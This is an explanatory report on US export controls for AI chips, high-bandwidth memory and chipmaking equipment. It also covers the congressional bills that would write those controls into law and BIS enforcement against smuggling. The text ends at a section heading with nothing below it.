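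The recommender exception adds another difficulty because bills and chip counts do not show whether ByteDance used a cluster to rank videos or to train a language model. An auditor could look for differences in how the chips communicate and how long jobs run, but would need more detailed logs, which the customer might object to sharing. AsiaOne reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have not decided how much of their 2027 spending to move to Chinese chips because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

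## Controls on the equipment, memory and factories behind AI chips

How far Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance can switch to Chinese chips depends on how many good ones Chinese factories can make. If those factories matched Nvidia's suppliers in quality and quantity, a ban on Nvidia's chips would mainly deprive Nvidia of sales. The United States therefore also restricts chipmaking machines and their servicing, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Chinese designers' access to foreign foundries.

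### The inputs that are hardest to replace

A lithography machine uses light to print the pattern of each layer of a chip onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China.

Chinese factories use older machines that print with 193-nanometre deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. To print the finest layers, they must expose the wafer several times with slightly different patterns. SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes Huawei's Ascend processors this way. Each extra exposure takes machine time and can be misaligned. Misalignment lowers the yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work).

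Factories also need machines that deposit thin films, etch material away and inspect the result. The main suppliers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC compete in etching and deposition but are much further behind in lithography.

These machines need spare parts, software updates and visits from trained engineers. Since 2022, Americans have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if they work for a foreign company. This gives Washington some influence over machines that Chinese factories already own.

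Three companies make nearly all the world's HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

### One machine under the foreign direct product rule

Suppose a Singapore company builds an advanced etching machine in Singapore and sells it to a Chinese-owned chip factory in Shanghai. The machine never enters the United States. Under a rule the Bureau of Industry and Security added in December 2024, the company would work through five questions.

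1. **Does the rule cover this type of machine?** It applies to listed kinds of advanced equipment, including certain etching, deposition and lithography machines. This one is on the list.
2. **Is there a link to American technology?** Any of three links is enough. The machine may be a direct product of controlled American technology or software. It may come from a plant whose main equipment is such a product. Or it may contain a part, such as a chip, from a plant of that kind. The third link covers almost any modern machine, because BIS tells exporters to presume that every chip factory uses at least one qualifying American tool.
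3. **Where is the machine going?** The rule applies if the seller knows that the destination is Macau or a D:5 country such as China.
4. **Does an exemption apply?** The company needs no American licence if it ships from one of the allied countries that BIS lists, or from a country with equivalent controls, and has no Chinese parent. Singapore is not on the list, so the company needs a licence unless Singapore has equivalent controls of its own.
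5. **Will BIS grant the licence?** It generally presumes denial for a Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips.

If the seller shipped the same machine from Japan, the process would end at the fourth question, and only Japanese law would apply. BIS justified the exemption by noting that the listed governments belong to international export-control groups and have the power to control key equipment themselves.

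A second rule from the same day covers a wider range of equipment, including less advanced machines, but applies only to certain customers. It first applied to 16 companies that BIS had marked with a "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. In January 2025, BIS extended it to any plant that makes advanced logic or memory chips, even if the owner is not on the list. This stops a listed company from avoiding the rule by ordering through a new subsidiary, provided the seller knows what the plant makes.

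BIS also removed the usual exclusion for foreign products with little American content. Equipment covered by these rules now falls under the EAR if it contains even one American chip.

### The rest of the December 2024 package

BIS introduced the two rules together with controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 companies to the Entity List, including Naura. It also published new warning signs for exporters. One is an order for advanced equipment from a factory that supposedly makes only older chips. Another is a physical connection between such a factory and a building that makes advanced chips, since wafers could move between them. The signs also include requests to service a machine that a third party has upgraded, or one that its owner may have obtained without a licence.

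The HBM control covers memory stacks with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This density is the stack's bandwidth divided by its area. A stack from the older HBM2E generation supplies roughly 460 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimetres, a density of about 4.2. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. BIS used density, as it did for processors, so that designers could not avoid the control by switching to smaller parts.

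The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews license applications for exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a presumption of denial for Chinese buyers and a presumption of approval for foreign-owned companies operating in China. A license exception allows American and allied companies to send HBM stacks with a memory bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter to certain packaging plants in China if they track every stack and report any that go missing.

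The export control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) covers HBM sold separately, but not HBM packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. Chinese companies could therefore still get HBM inside Nvidia's H20 while that chip was sold in China. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that some HBM had also reached China loosely attached to cheap logic chips, so that buyers could remove it and use it elsewhere.

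To keep China from making its own HBM, BIS changed its definition of an advanced memory factory. The old definition was based on the size of a chip's features, so manufacturers could increase density by stacking memory without triggering the controls. The new one used the area of each memory cell and the amount of memory per square millimetre. BIS took its first numbers from an industry roadmap, then found that real chips did not match them. Six weeks later, it raised the cell-area limit from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometres, which brought more factories under the controls.

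### Dutch and Japanese controls

Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The list covers cleaning, deposition, etching, lithography and inspection, so it affects Tokyo Electron as well as the lithography companies Nikon and Canon. The rules do not name China, but exports to China need individual approval, while exports to many friendly countries go through a simpler process.

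The Netherlands added ASML's more advanced DUV machines to its export controls in September 2023 and two older models a year later. ASML had previously needed American licences to ship those two models to advanced Chinese factories. In April 2025, the Dutch government extended its controls to more measuring and inspection equipment.

Japan and the Netherlands mainly control exports by type of machine, while BIS also considers which factory will receive the machine. Applied Materials may therefore need a licence to sell an ordinary tool to a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips, while Tokyo Electron can sell a similar tool without one. The American company then loses the sale, and the plant still gets its equipment. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would press allies to close such gaps.

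### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

A Chinese company that cannot buy the best equipment may still be able to order chips from a foreign foundry. In 2020, BIS restricted chips made for Huawei, so the company could not legally do this. In October 2024, however, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a processor die made by TSMC.

TSMC had been making a matching chip for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, and stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. CSIS, citing government sources, later reported that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had obtained them. The newer Ascend 910C uses two dies, so 2 million would be enough for 1 million processors before packaging losses.

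In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned foundries to investigate orders for chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS acknowledged in January 2025 that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. Some contracts barred foundries from examining customers' designs, and a customer could order dies that seemed modest in performance and have another company package them into a much more powerful chip.

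Under the January 2025 foundry due diligence rule, when a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, BIS presumes that it is a controlled data-centre chip. The company needs any licence that such a chip would require unless it overcomes the presumption in one of three ways.

| Way to overcome the presumption | January 2025 | Since November 19, 2026 |
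|---|---|---|
| BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer counts as "authorised" | Open to designers that meet the conditions | Still available |
| The foundry packages the chip outside China and the other restricted destinations, and confirms a low transistor count | Open to any designer | Closed to designers from certain countries |
| A packaging company on BIS's approved list confirms a low transistor count | Open to any designer | Closed to designers from certain countries |

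The first approved list had 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and MediaTek. Other designers based in Taiwan or certain allied countries could have "authorised" status if the foundry reported on them to BIS every quarter. The foundry also had to state on a form, among other things, whether the customer was offering to pay too much. Under the January 2025 text, designers seeking authorised status after April 13, 2026 would have to apply for full approval, and their authorised status would lapse after 180 days.

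To compare a chip with the usual limit of 30 billion transistors, the manufacturer multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimetre. At 90 million per square millimetre, about the density of TSMC's 7-nanometre process, a die reaches the limit at 333 square millimetres. The limit applies to the total for all the dies in a package, so dividing one large chip into four small ones in the same package does not avoid it.

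### What changed in November 2026

The November 2026 rule leaves some designers with only the first option. According to Morrison Foerster, this depends on where the designer is located or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The Korean news article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) lists the affected places as Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia, plus Malaysia and the four other countries for which the same rule added licence requirements.

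The change targets Chinese-backed companies that set up in Southeast Asia, keep each chip below the transistor limit and order from foundries in Taiwan or South Korea. BIS said the change would give the government "critical oversight" of companies using advanced factories in third countries.

The rule also covers chips that are clearly not AI processors. Suppose a Malaysian company designs a 12-nanometre networking chip with 2 billion transistors. Before November, TSMC could package the chip, confirm the count and ship it. Now TSMC's confirmation is no longer enough, so BIS presumes that the chip is a data-centre processor and requires a licence to send it to Malaysia. The designer could seek approval from BIS, but it could not become "authorised" because Malaysia is not among the eligible countries.

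The designers who relied on the two closed options were mostly small and medium-sized firms without approval, as 이 notes. Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies could also lose some business because of the change, since six of the 24 packaging companies on BIS's list are South Korean. The early effects may be small. SkyeChip, a Malaysian designer, told its stock exchange in November that it expected no material effect on its results for the year ending March 2027, though it was still taking legal advice, according to Design & Reuse's *SkyeChip sees no material impact from new US chip export restrictions*.

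### Foreign-owned factories in China

Some of the most advanced chip factories in China belong to foreign companies. Samsung makes storage chips in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi, and TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing. BIS did not want to shut these plants when it restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2022, and it later gave their owners "validated end user" status, which is standing permission to import American tools.

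In 2025, the Trump administration withdrew this permission, first from the Samsung and SK Hynix plants and then from TSMC's Nanjing plant (Fortune, 2025). The change took effect at the end of that year.

Without a replacement, the companies' suppliers would have needed a separate licence for each controlled shipment, including routine spare parts. The U.S. government approved annual licences for Samsung and SK Hynix for 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC had also received one for Nanjing. These licences let the factories keep importing controlled goods without approval for each shipment, but the companies need new permission for 2027.

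The Commerce Department planned to let existing operations continue but not to approve more capacity or major upgrades, according to IBS Electronics, a component supplier citing Reuters. Chip factories need regular upgrades to stay competitive, so the plants would slowly fall behind. The policy limits the advanced equipment and know-how in China, but it could also help Chinese memory makers take customers from Samsung and SK Hynix. Annual renewal also lets Washington ask South Korea and Taiwan for something in return each year.

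### Slower production or faster substitution

Supporters of equipment controls say the controls hold back Chinese chip production where it is weakest. Critics say the controls push Chinese factories to buy from Chinese toolmakers, which gives those toolmakers the income and experience they need to catch up.

Tool sales partly support both sides. The House Select Committee on China found that the five largest foreign toolmakers sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022 and 39% of their total sales. The controls did not stop China from expanding. However, much of the equipment was for older chips, and some companies bought early in case the rules tightened. The distinction between equipment for older and advanced chips is also imperfect, because a DUV machine bought for older chips can print parts of an advanced one.

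Naura's revenue doubled between 2022 and 2024, to about 30 billion yuan ($4 billion), which was about a ninth of what the five foreign companies sold in China. Beijing had been trying to build an independent chip industry for decades before the controls, so the controls cannot explain all of Naura's growth. But they gave Chinese factories a reason to try domestic tools they might otherwise have avoided. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to use domestic tools for at least half of the equipment in new capacity.

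A factory can make more working chips without new machines by raising its yield, the share of dies that work. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that Huawei's yield on AI chips had risen from about 20% to nearly 40% in a year. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres, roughly the size of the Ascend 910B's. Raising the yield from 20% to 40% would increase the number of working dies per wafer from 16 to 32, so Huawei would get twice as many chips from the same equipment. It would still discard more than half of the dies it made, which raises the cost of each working chip, as the lithography controls are meant to do.

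Stockpiles make it harder to judge the controls by China's current output. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were buying extra HBM from Samsung because they expected restrictions. SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had access to about 13 million HBM stacks. At eight stacks per Ascend 910C, that would supply about 1.6 million processors. A company using stockpiled TSMC dies and Samsung memory can report rising production even if Chinese factories could not have made either part in those quantities. The HBM control should have its full effect only when the stockpile runs out, and by then Chinese memory makers may have a replacement.

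Lithography provides the strongest evidence that controls can cause long delays. Reuters reported in December 2025 that researchers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government wanted it to make them by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The Netherlands first held back an EUV machine bound for China in 2019, so even meeting the official target would mean a nine-year delay.

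## How Congress changes chip export policy

BIS wrote nearly all the controls on AI chips, data centres and chipmaking equipment, and a president can have BIS relax them. Congress may soon put some of these controls into law. On December 8, 2026, House and Senate negotiators released a defence bill that would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and push allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment. As of December 9, neither chamber had voted on this text.

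### The tools Congress has

Congress can reliably bind BIS only by passing a statute. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In the Senate, most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, so 41 senators can block them.

Congress also sets BIS's budget, which rose from $191 million in fiscal year 2025 to $235 million in 2026. A funding law can include a rider, a clause that bars an agency from spending money on a particular activity, such as processing a certain kind of licence. Riders normally lapse after a year.

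Under ECRA, the chair or the senior minority member of a committee responsible for export controls can ask BIS for licence records that the public cannot see. A committee can also issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents, but enforcing it against an unwilling official can take years in court.

The Senate must confirm the official who runs BIS, and a senator can delay confirmation with a "hold", a warning that the senator will object to a quick vote. Senators use holds to extract promises from an administration. In 2025, the Senate weakened holds by letting the majority confirm many lower-level nominees in a single vote.

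Members without a majority often turn to publicity. When President Xi Jinping met President Trump in September 2026, Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference to press Trump on China, as Roll Call reported.

### Two committees and one defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee handle export controls. After the Second World War, the banking committees of both chambers dealt with them as part of managing scarce goods, but the House moved the subject to its foreign affairs committee in the 1970s.

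A chip bill has to interest two groups of lawmakers with different priorities. Senate Banking spends much of its time on banks and housing, and a bill that passes the House easily can stall there. The House passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, which expired when that Congress ended. The House passed the act again in January 2026, 369 to 22, but it has not become law.

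Lawmakers can get around this by using the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so they attach measures that would struggle to get a vote of their own. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, found that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 had gone through the defence bill. The measures need not concern defence. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a State Department bill, a water projects bill and the Fix Our Forests Act.

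The leaders of the Armed Services Committees negotiate the final text, but they usually want the consent of the committee that would normally handle an added measure. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last approval for the 2026 chip bills came on December 3 from Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee. This custom let the bills skip a separate Senate vote, but it also meant Scott could probably have kept them out.

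### How the GAIN AI Act failed in 2025

The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips. Before selling them to China or another country of concern, a company would have had to certify that it had offered the chips to American customers first, had no backlog of American orders, and was not giving the foreign buyer a better price.

The Senate passed the act in October 2025 as part of its defence bill. Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve other countries, and that the act would solve a problem that did not exist. The Business Times reported that Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the act with White House support. Negotiators left the act out of the final defence bill.

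Congressional negotiators released their text of the FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) on December 7, 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *US House Passes FY 2026 NDAA that Includes BIOSECURE*. The next day, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China.

Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) notes that the administration included the act's core principles in the January 2026 rule on H200 sales. Under that rule, exporters must show that Chinese sales will not delay American orders. But BIS can drop this requirement at any time, whereas it could not drop one set by statute.

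### Why three chip bills got further in 2026

Ten days after Trump's H200 announcement, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of House Foreign Affairs, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. His committee approved it on January 21, 2026. Banks, a Republican, introduced a Senate version in April with Warren, a Democrat, as co-lead and two more sponsors from each party, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

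By July, lawmakers were trying to add this act, along with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, to the defence bill. The House passed its version of the bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. That vote is a poor measure of support for chip controls, because most Democrats opposed the bill over the war in Iran.

The full Senate had passed the GAIN AI Act, but the negotiators dropped it. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) says the new text came from the House bill and a Senate version that only the committee had approved. In both years, therefore, the consent of a few leaders seems to have mattered more than a Senate vote.

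The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave those leaders a reason to act. Huang had had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that prosecutors are investigating over the diversion of Nvidia products to China. U.S. officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

Scott led a public hearing with Huang on December 3. Huang apologised for falling short of company standards and said he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He denied sharing sensitive information and said Nvidia had complied with the export rules. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Lawmakers have also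 sought testimony from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Scott approved the bills before the hearing began, and congressional leaders had already agreed to include them in the package. The Business Times reported that criticism of Huang pushed lawmakers to back the package, but the scandal probably sped up an existing plan and made it harder for Nvidia to stop the bills as it had a year earlier.

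### What the negotiated bill would do

| Act | Main requirement | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH | Ban Blackwell-class sales to China and other countries of concern for 18 months, and give Congress a role in other advanced chip exports | BIS could no longer approve Blackwell sales by changing its policy |
| Chip Security | Make businesses track their chips to combat smuggling | Companies would have to follow chips after selling them |
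| MATCH | Press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China | Some tools that foreign companies can now sell would need American permission or become off limits |

These descriptions draw on The Business Times and on Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under President Biden, told them that the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips.

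That requirement would go further than BIS's November 2026 rule, which controls the chips that go into overseas data centres but not the rental of those chips. The requirement could also cover Chinese customers of data centres in the United States, depending on how the department wrote it.

The more cautious Remote Access Security Act would let the government control remote access under ECRA, but would leave the administration to decide whether to do so.

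As introduced in the Senate in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for advanced chips. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone somewhere other than its intended destination or that someone had tampered with it.

The MATCH Act addresses differences between American and allied equipment controls. As first proposed, it gave allied governments 150 days to match American restrictions, after which the United States would extend its own controls to their companies' machines. McGuire said that negotiators had softened the act but that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that companies can now sell to China.

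### How the AI OVERWATCH Act changed

The ban on chip sales became narrower and firmer as the bill moved through Congress. The first two date columns below compare the House's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) with the Senate version, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*.

| | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting ban | None | Chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, and some newer chips with a TPP as low as 4,800 |
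| Temporary ban | All covered chips, until 14 days after the administration sends Congress a strategy | Less powerful covered chips, on the same terms |
| Notice to Congress before BIS approves a licence | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 for applications made between July 10 and September 7 |
| Existing licences | Cancelled | Cancelled |

Mast's version covered far more chips than the current rules do. A data-centre chip would need a licence if it met the usual limits on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, or if its memory bandwidth was at least 1,400 gigabytes per second. The H20 falls just outside 3A090, but Mast's version would cover it because its bandwidth is almost three times the 1,400-gigabyte threshold.

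But the first ban could have lasted only two weeks if an administration that wanted to sell chips had submitted the strategy on the day the bill became law. If BIS had also notified Congress of a licence that day, it could have approved the licence after 30 days. The bill set no deadline for the strategy, so an administration that opposed sales could have delayed it for years.

The Senate bill's lasting ban used the same TPP limit as BIS's January 2026 rule, so it would cover the B200 but not the H200. Nvidia had designed chips to fall just under earlier thresholds, and the bill's lower limit for newer chips would stop it from doing so again with a TPP of 20,999.

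By July, Banks was describing an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that exports would not reduce the American supply, divert factory capacity or give unauthorised users remote access. H200 sales could therefore continue. If the president signed the bill on December 18, 2026, an 18-month ban would run until June 2028, seven months before the end of his term.

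### Congressional review, step by step

Under Mast's bill, Congress could try to stop a sale of less advanced chips, for example if BIS wanted to let Alibaba buy 50,000 H200s after the temporary ban ended.

1. BIS would send House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking the licence application, including the quantity, the buyer, the conditions and several certifications. It could not issue the licence for at least 30 days.
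2. A member would introduce a joint resolution to prohibit the sale. In the Senate, a 1976 law on arms sales would let supporters force the resolution out of committee after ten days and limit debate to ten hours. The House would give it priority only after a committee had approved it, so the committee could stop it by doing nothing.
3. Both chambers would have to pass the resolution by a simple majority. The president would then have ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it.
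4. After a veto, Congress could still block the sale with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member voted, that would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

The 30-day limit makes a veto harder to override. The president has ten days, excluding Sundays, to act on a resolution, which is 11 or 12 calendar days. If both chambers passed the resolution on day 18, the president could wait until day 29 or 30 to veto it, leaving almost no time for each chamber to vote again. Congress could still pass a law after the deadline, but by then BIS might have issued the licence and Nvidia might have shipped the chips.

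Banks's July summary of the Senate version mentions the certifications to Congress but not a vote to block a licence. A duty to inform Congress alone gives opponents time to object but no fast route to a vote.

### Why Congress would rarely block a sale

Congress cannot simply give itself the final say over licences, because of the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling in *INS v. Chadha*. Immigration officials had let Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa, remain in the United States. The law let either chamber of Congress overturn such a decision, and the House did so. The Court held that Congress could change someone's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president.

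Before *Chadha*, Congress could block an arms sale with a concurrent resolution, which both chambers must pass but which does not go to the president. In 1986, after the ruling, lawmakers replaced this with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a resolution of disapproval. It came closest in 1986, when both chambers voted to stop a missile sale to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution after dropping Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the package, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. In 2019, Congress passed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

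Chip sales would probably follow the same pattern. BIS answers to the president, so the president is likely to support, or at least accept, any licence it sends to Congress. To block a specific deal, opponents would need many members of the president's own party to vote against it.

Congress can assemble the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. In January 2021, it overrode Trump's veto of the defence bill that authorised the CHIPS factory subsidies, though that bill also contained a year's worth of defence policy. The Remote Access Security Act won 94% of the votes cast in the House, but that vote did not require Republicans to cancel a sale that Trump had approved.

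A bill that Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced in August 2025 would have reversed the default by blocking most advanced chip shipments to China unless Congress passed a joint resolution of approval, according to Congress.wiki. This would satisfy *Chadha*, since both chambers and the president would still have to act, but it would amount to a near-total ban because Congress would have to pass a law for each shipment.

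The certifications in Mast's bill might stop more sales than a vote in Congress would. BIS would have to certify that parts such as high-bandwidth memory were plentiful enough to meet all American demand, which would be difficult during a shortage. It would also have to certify that the sale would not harm the American lead in installed computing power. That requirement, read literally, could rule out almost any large sale to China. Officials could treat small reductions in the lead as harmless, but they would have to give Congress their analysis.

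Congressional review could also affect a sale before any vote. Reagan changed the 1986 package to win over senators. A company might similarly ask for fewer chips or choose a less controversial buyer if it knew two committees would see the application.

### The arguments over the bill

Supporters mainly want rules that a president cannot trade away or quietly relax. Within eight months in 2025, the government went from restricting the H20 to allowing sales of the much stronger H200. Banks presents his act as reinforcing Trump's restrictions, which makes it easier for Republicans to support. In the House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar called advanced chips the foundation of economic growth and military power.

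The ban might change little at first because BIS already reviews Blackwell sales to China under a presumption of denial. Its value to supporters depends on whether the administration would otherwise have allowed those sales before mid-2028. The MATCH Act could have an effect sooner because it covers equipment that Chinese factories can still buy.

Opponents object both to the chip measures and to their inclusion in the defence bill, the NDAA. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt (2026) argued that Congress should leave the measures out to avoid harming the American AI chip industry. Separate bills would let members vote on each policy. Without them, a member who dislikes the MATCH Act must accept it or vote against the entire defence bill, which is more than 4,000 pages long.

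Statutes are also harder to correct than agency rules. BIS changed its memory-factory definition within six weeks when real chips did not match its numbers. Congress might need another defence bill to make a similar change to a statute. To make corrections easier, the drafts let the Commerce Department update the thresholds, but only after a long delay.

In July, Beijing condemned the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China can also retaliate, as it showed with its restrictions on rare earths. Trump got China to pause those restrictions partly by suspending the Affiliates Rule, and he could not suspend a statute unless Congress had given him that power. Supporters see this limit as an advantage, but it would leave the United States with less to offer in the next negotiation.

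### How to follow a chip bill

A bill's name is a poor guide to its current contents. Congress.gov, the official legislative website, lists Mast's bill as H.R. 6875 and Banks's as S. 4456, with the original text and any committee version of each. The negotiated defence bill is a new bill, and its December 8 draft did not yet have a number. Someone following only H.R. 6875 could see no further action even after its contents had become law.

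Changes to a bill often appear in amendments before they appear on the bill's main page. House members file proposed changes to the defence bill with the Rules Committee. The text Mast filed in the House in late June 2026 would have made the Commerce Department wait 24 months after the strategy before changing the chip thresholds, up from 18 in the original. Senate amendments appear in the Congressional Record, the daily account of proceedings. For example, Adam Schiff and Banks submitted amendment 6561 to S. 4784, the Senate's defence bill. Most such amendments never get a vote.

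Lobbying letters can show what interest groups want negotiators to change. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) went to the chairs and senior minority members of the two Armed Services Committees, the four people central to the final negotiations. Outside comparisons are also useful, such as *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), which set out the two chambers' positions in October, before the leaders had settled their differences.

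Press releases can overstate a bill's progress. In January, the Select Committee announced the "passage" of the AI OVERWATCH Act, but only a committee had passed it. Banks announced in July that he had secured his act's inclusion in the Senate defence bill, but negotiations continued for another five months. The final text and the joint explanatory statement, in which negotiators describe their choices, are better evidence of what Congress intends.

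The next steps could come quickly. In 2025, the House passed the defence bill three days after negotiators released it, and Trump signed it eight days later, on December 18. At the same pace, the 2026 bill would become law on December 19.

A separate dispute over voting rules is a possible obstacle. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported in July that House Republicans planned to attach the SAVE America Act to the bill, and that Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him that act. The act would tighten voter ID rules. None of the nine divisions in the December text is named after it.

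## Smuggling, enforcement and chip location checks

Unless Congress passes the Chip Security Act, finding out where chips go after a sale falls mostly to BIS. The agency had 299 enforcement positions in fiscal year 2026 to cover every kind of export it controls, from AI servers to aircraft parts.

### Agents, prosecutors and money

BIS employs special agents who investigate violations and can make arrests. They take criminal cases to Justice Department prosecutors, often working with the FBI, while BIS brings civil cases itself. Its export control officers, based at American embassies and consulates, check foreign buyers.

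In his testimony as head of BIS, Kessler (2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*) described these resources as "spread too thin" and asked Congress for a large increase.

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

On January 23, President Trump signed the act that funds BIS for 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). About half of BIS's $235 million went to enforcement. For 2027, BIS requested $450 million in total, including money for 290 more agents, Mondaq reported. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million, but that bill is not law.

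The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put the average workload at 26 cases and 19 leads per agent. An agent who worked 230 days a year, ignored the leads and split the time equally among the cases would have about nine days for each case.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House panel in April that fines would cover the cost of new agents, Roll Call (2026) reported. According to Kessler, BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, which is more than the bureau's whole budget. But the largest recent fines came from established companies that could afford them. A smuggler's shell company may have almost no assets left in the United States by the time agents find it, so more enforcement against chip smuggling could lead to many arrests but raise little revenue.

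### Checks, fines and charges

In an end-use check, an officer visits a foreign buyer, either before BIS decides on a licence or after the goods arrive. The officer checks whether the business is real and whether the goods are where the exporter said they would be. For servers, this can mean comparing serial numbers with shipping records.

The host government has to allow the visit. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which stops exporters from using licence exceptions to supply it. After another 60 days, BIS can move the buyer to the Entity List. The threat of listing works best on companies that want to keep buying under their own names.

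BIS can fine a company for a violation without proving that the company knew it was breaking the rules. The maximum fine is roughly $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar a company from taking part in American exports, which could be far more damaging than a fine. Criminal prosecutors must prove that the defendant broke the law willfully. The maximum criminal penalty under ECRA is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation.

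In February 2026, Applied Materials received the maximum civil fine, about $252 million, for sending chipmaking equipment to the Chinese foundry SMIC in 56 shipments without the necessary licences. The fine was twice the equipment's value of about $126 million and the second-highest in BIS's history, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). The equipment was assembled in South Korea, reportedly with mostly American parts, and ArentFox Schiff thought the case raised significant questions about how companies should treat such products.

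BIS also imposed a suspended three-year export ban, which takes effect only if Applied Materials fails to pay or to meet audit conditions. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without action, according to Tom's Hardware.

In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls through sales to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. Its civil and criminal penalties totaled more than $140 million, including a $95 million civil penalty.

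Both cases concerned conduct that was years old, and BIS charged Applied Materials under the 2020 to 2022 versions of its rules. Large fines may make other companies more careful, but they do not recover equipment that a Chinese factory has been using for years. Fines are also less effective if exporters cannot find out what the rules require. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) found that government training and outreach had slowed as penalties rose.

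### Operation Gatekeeper

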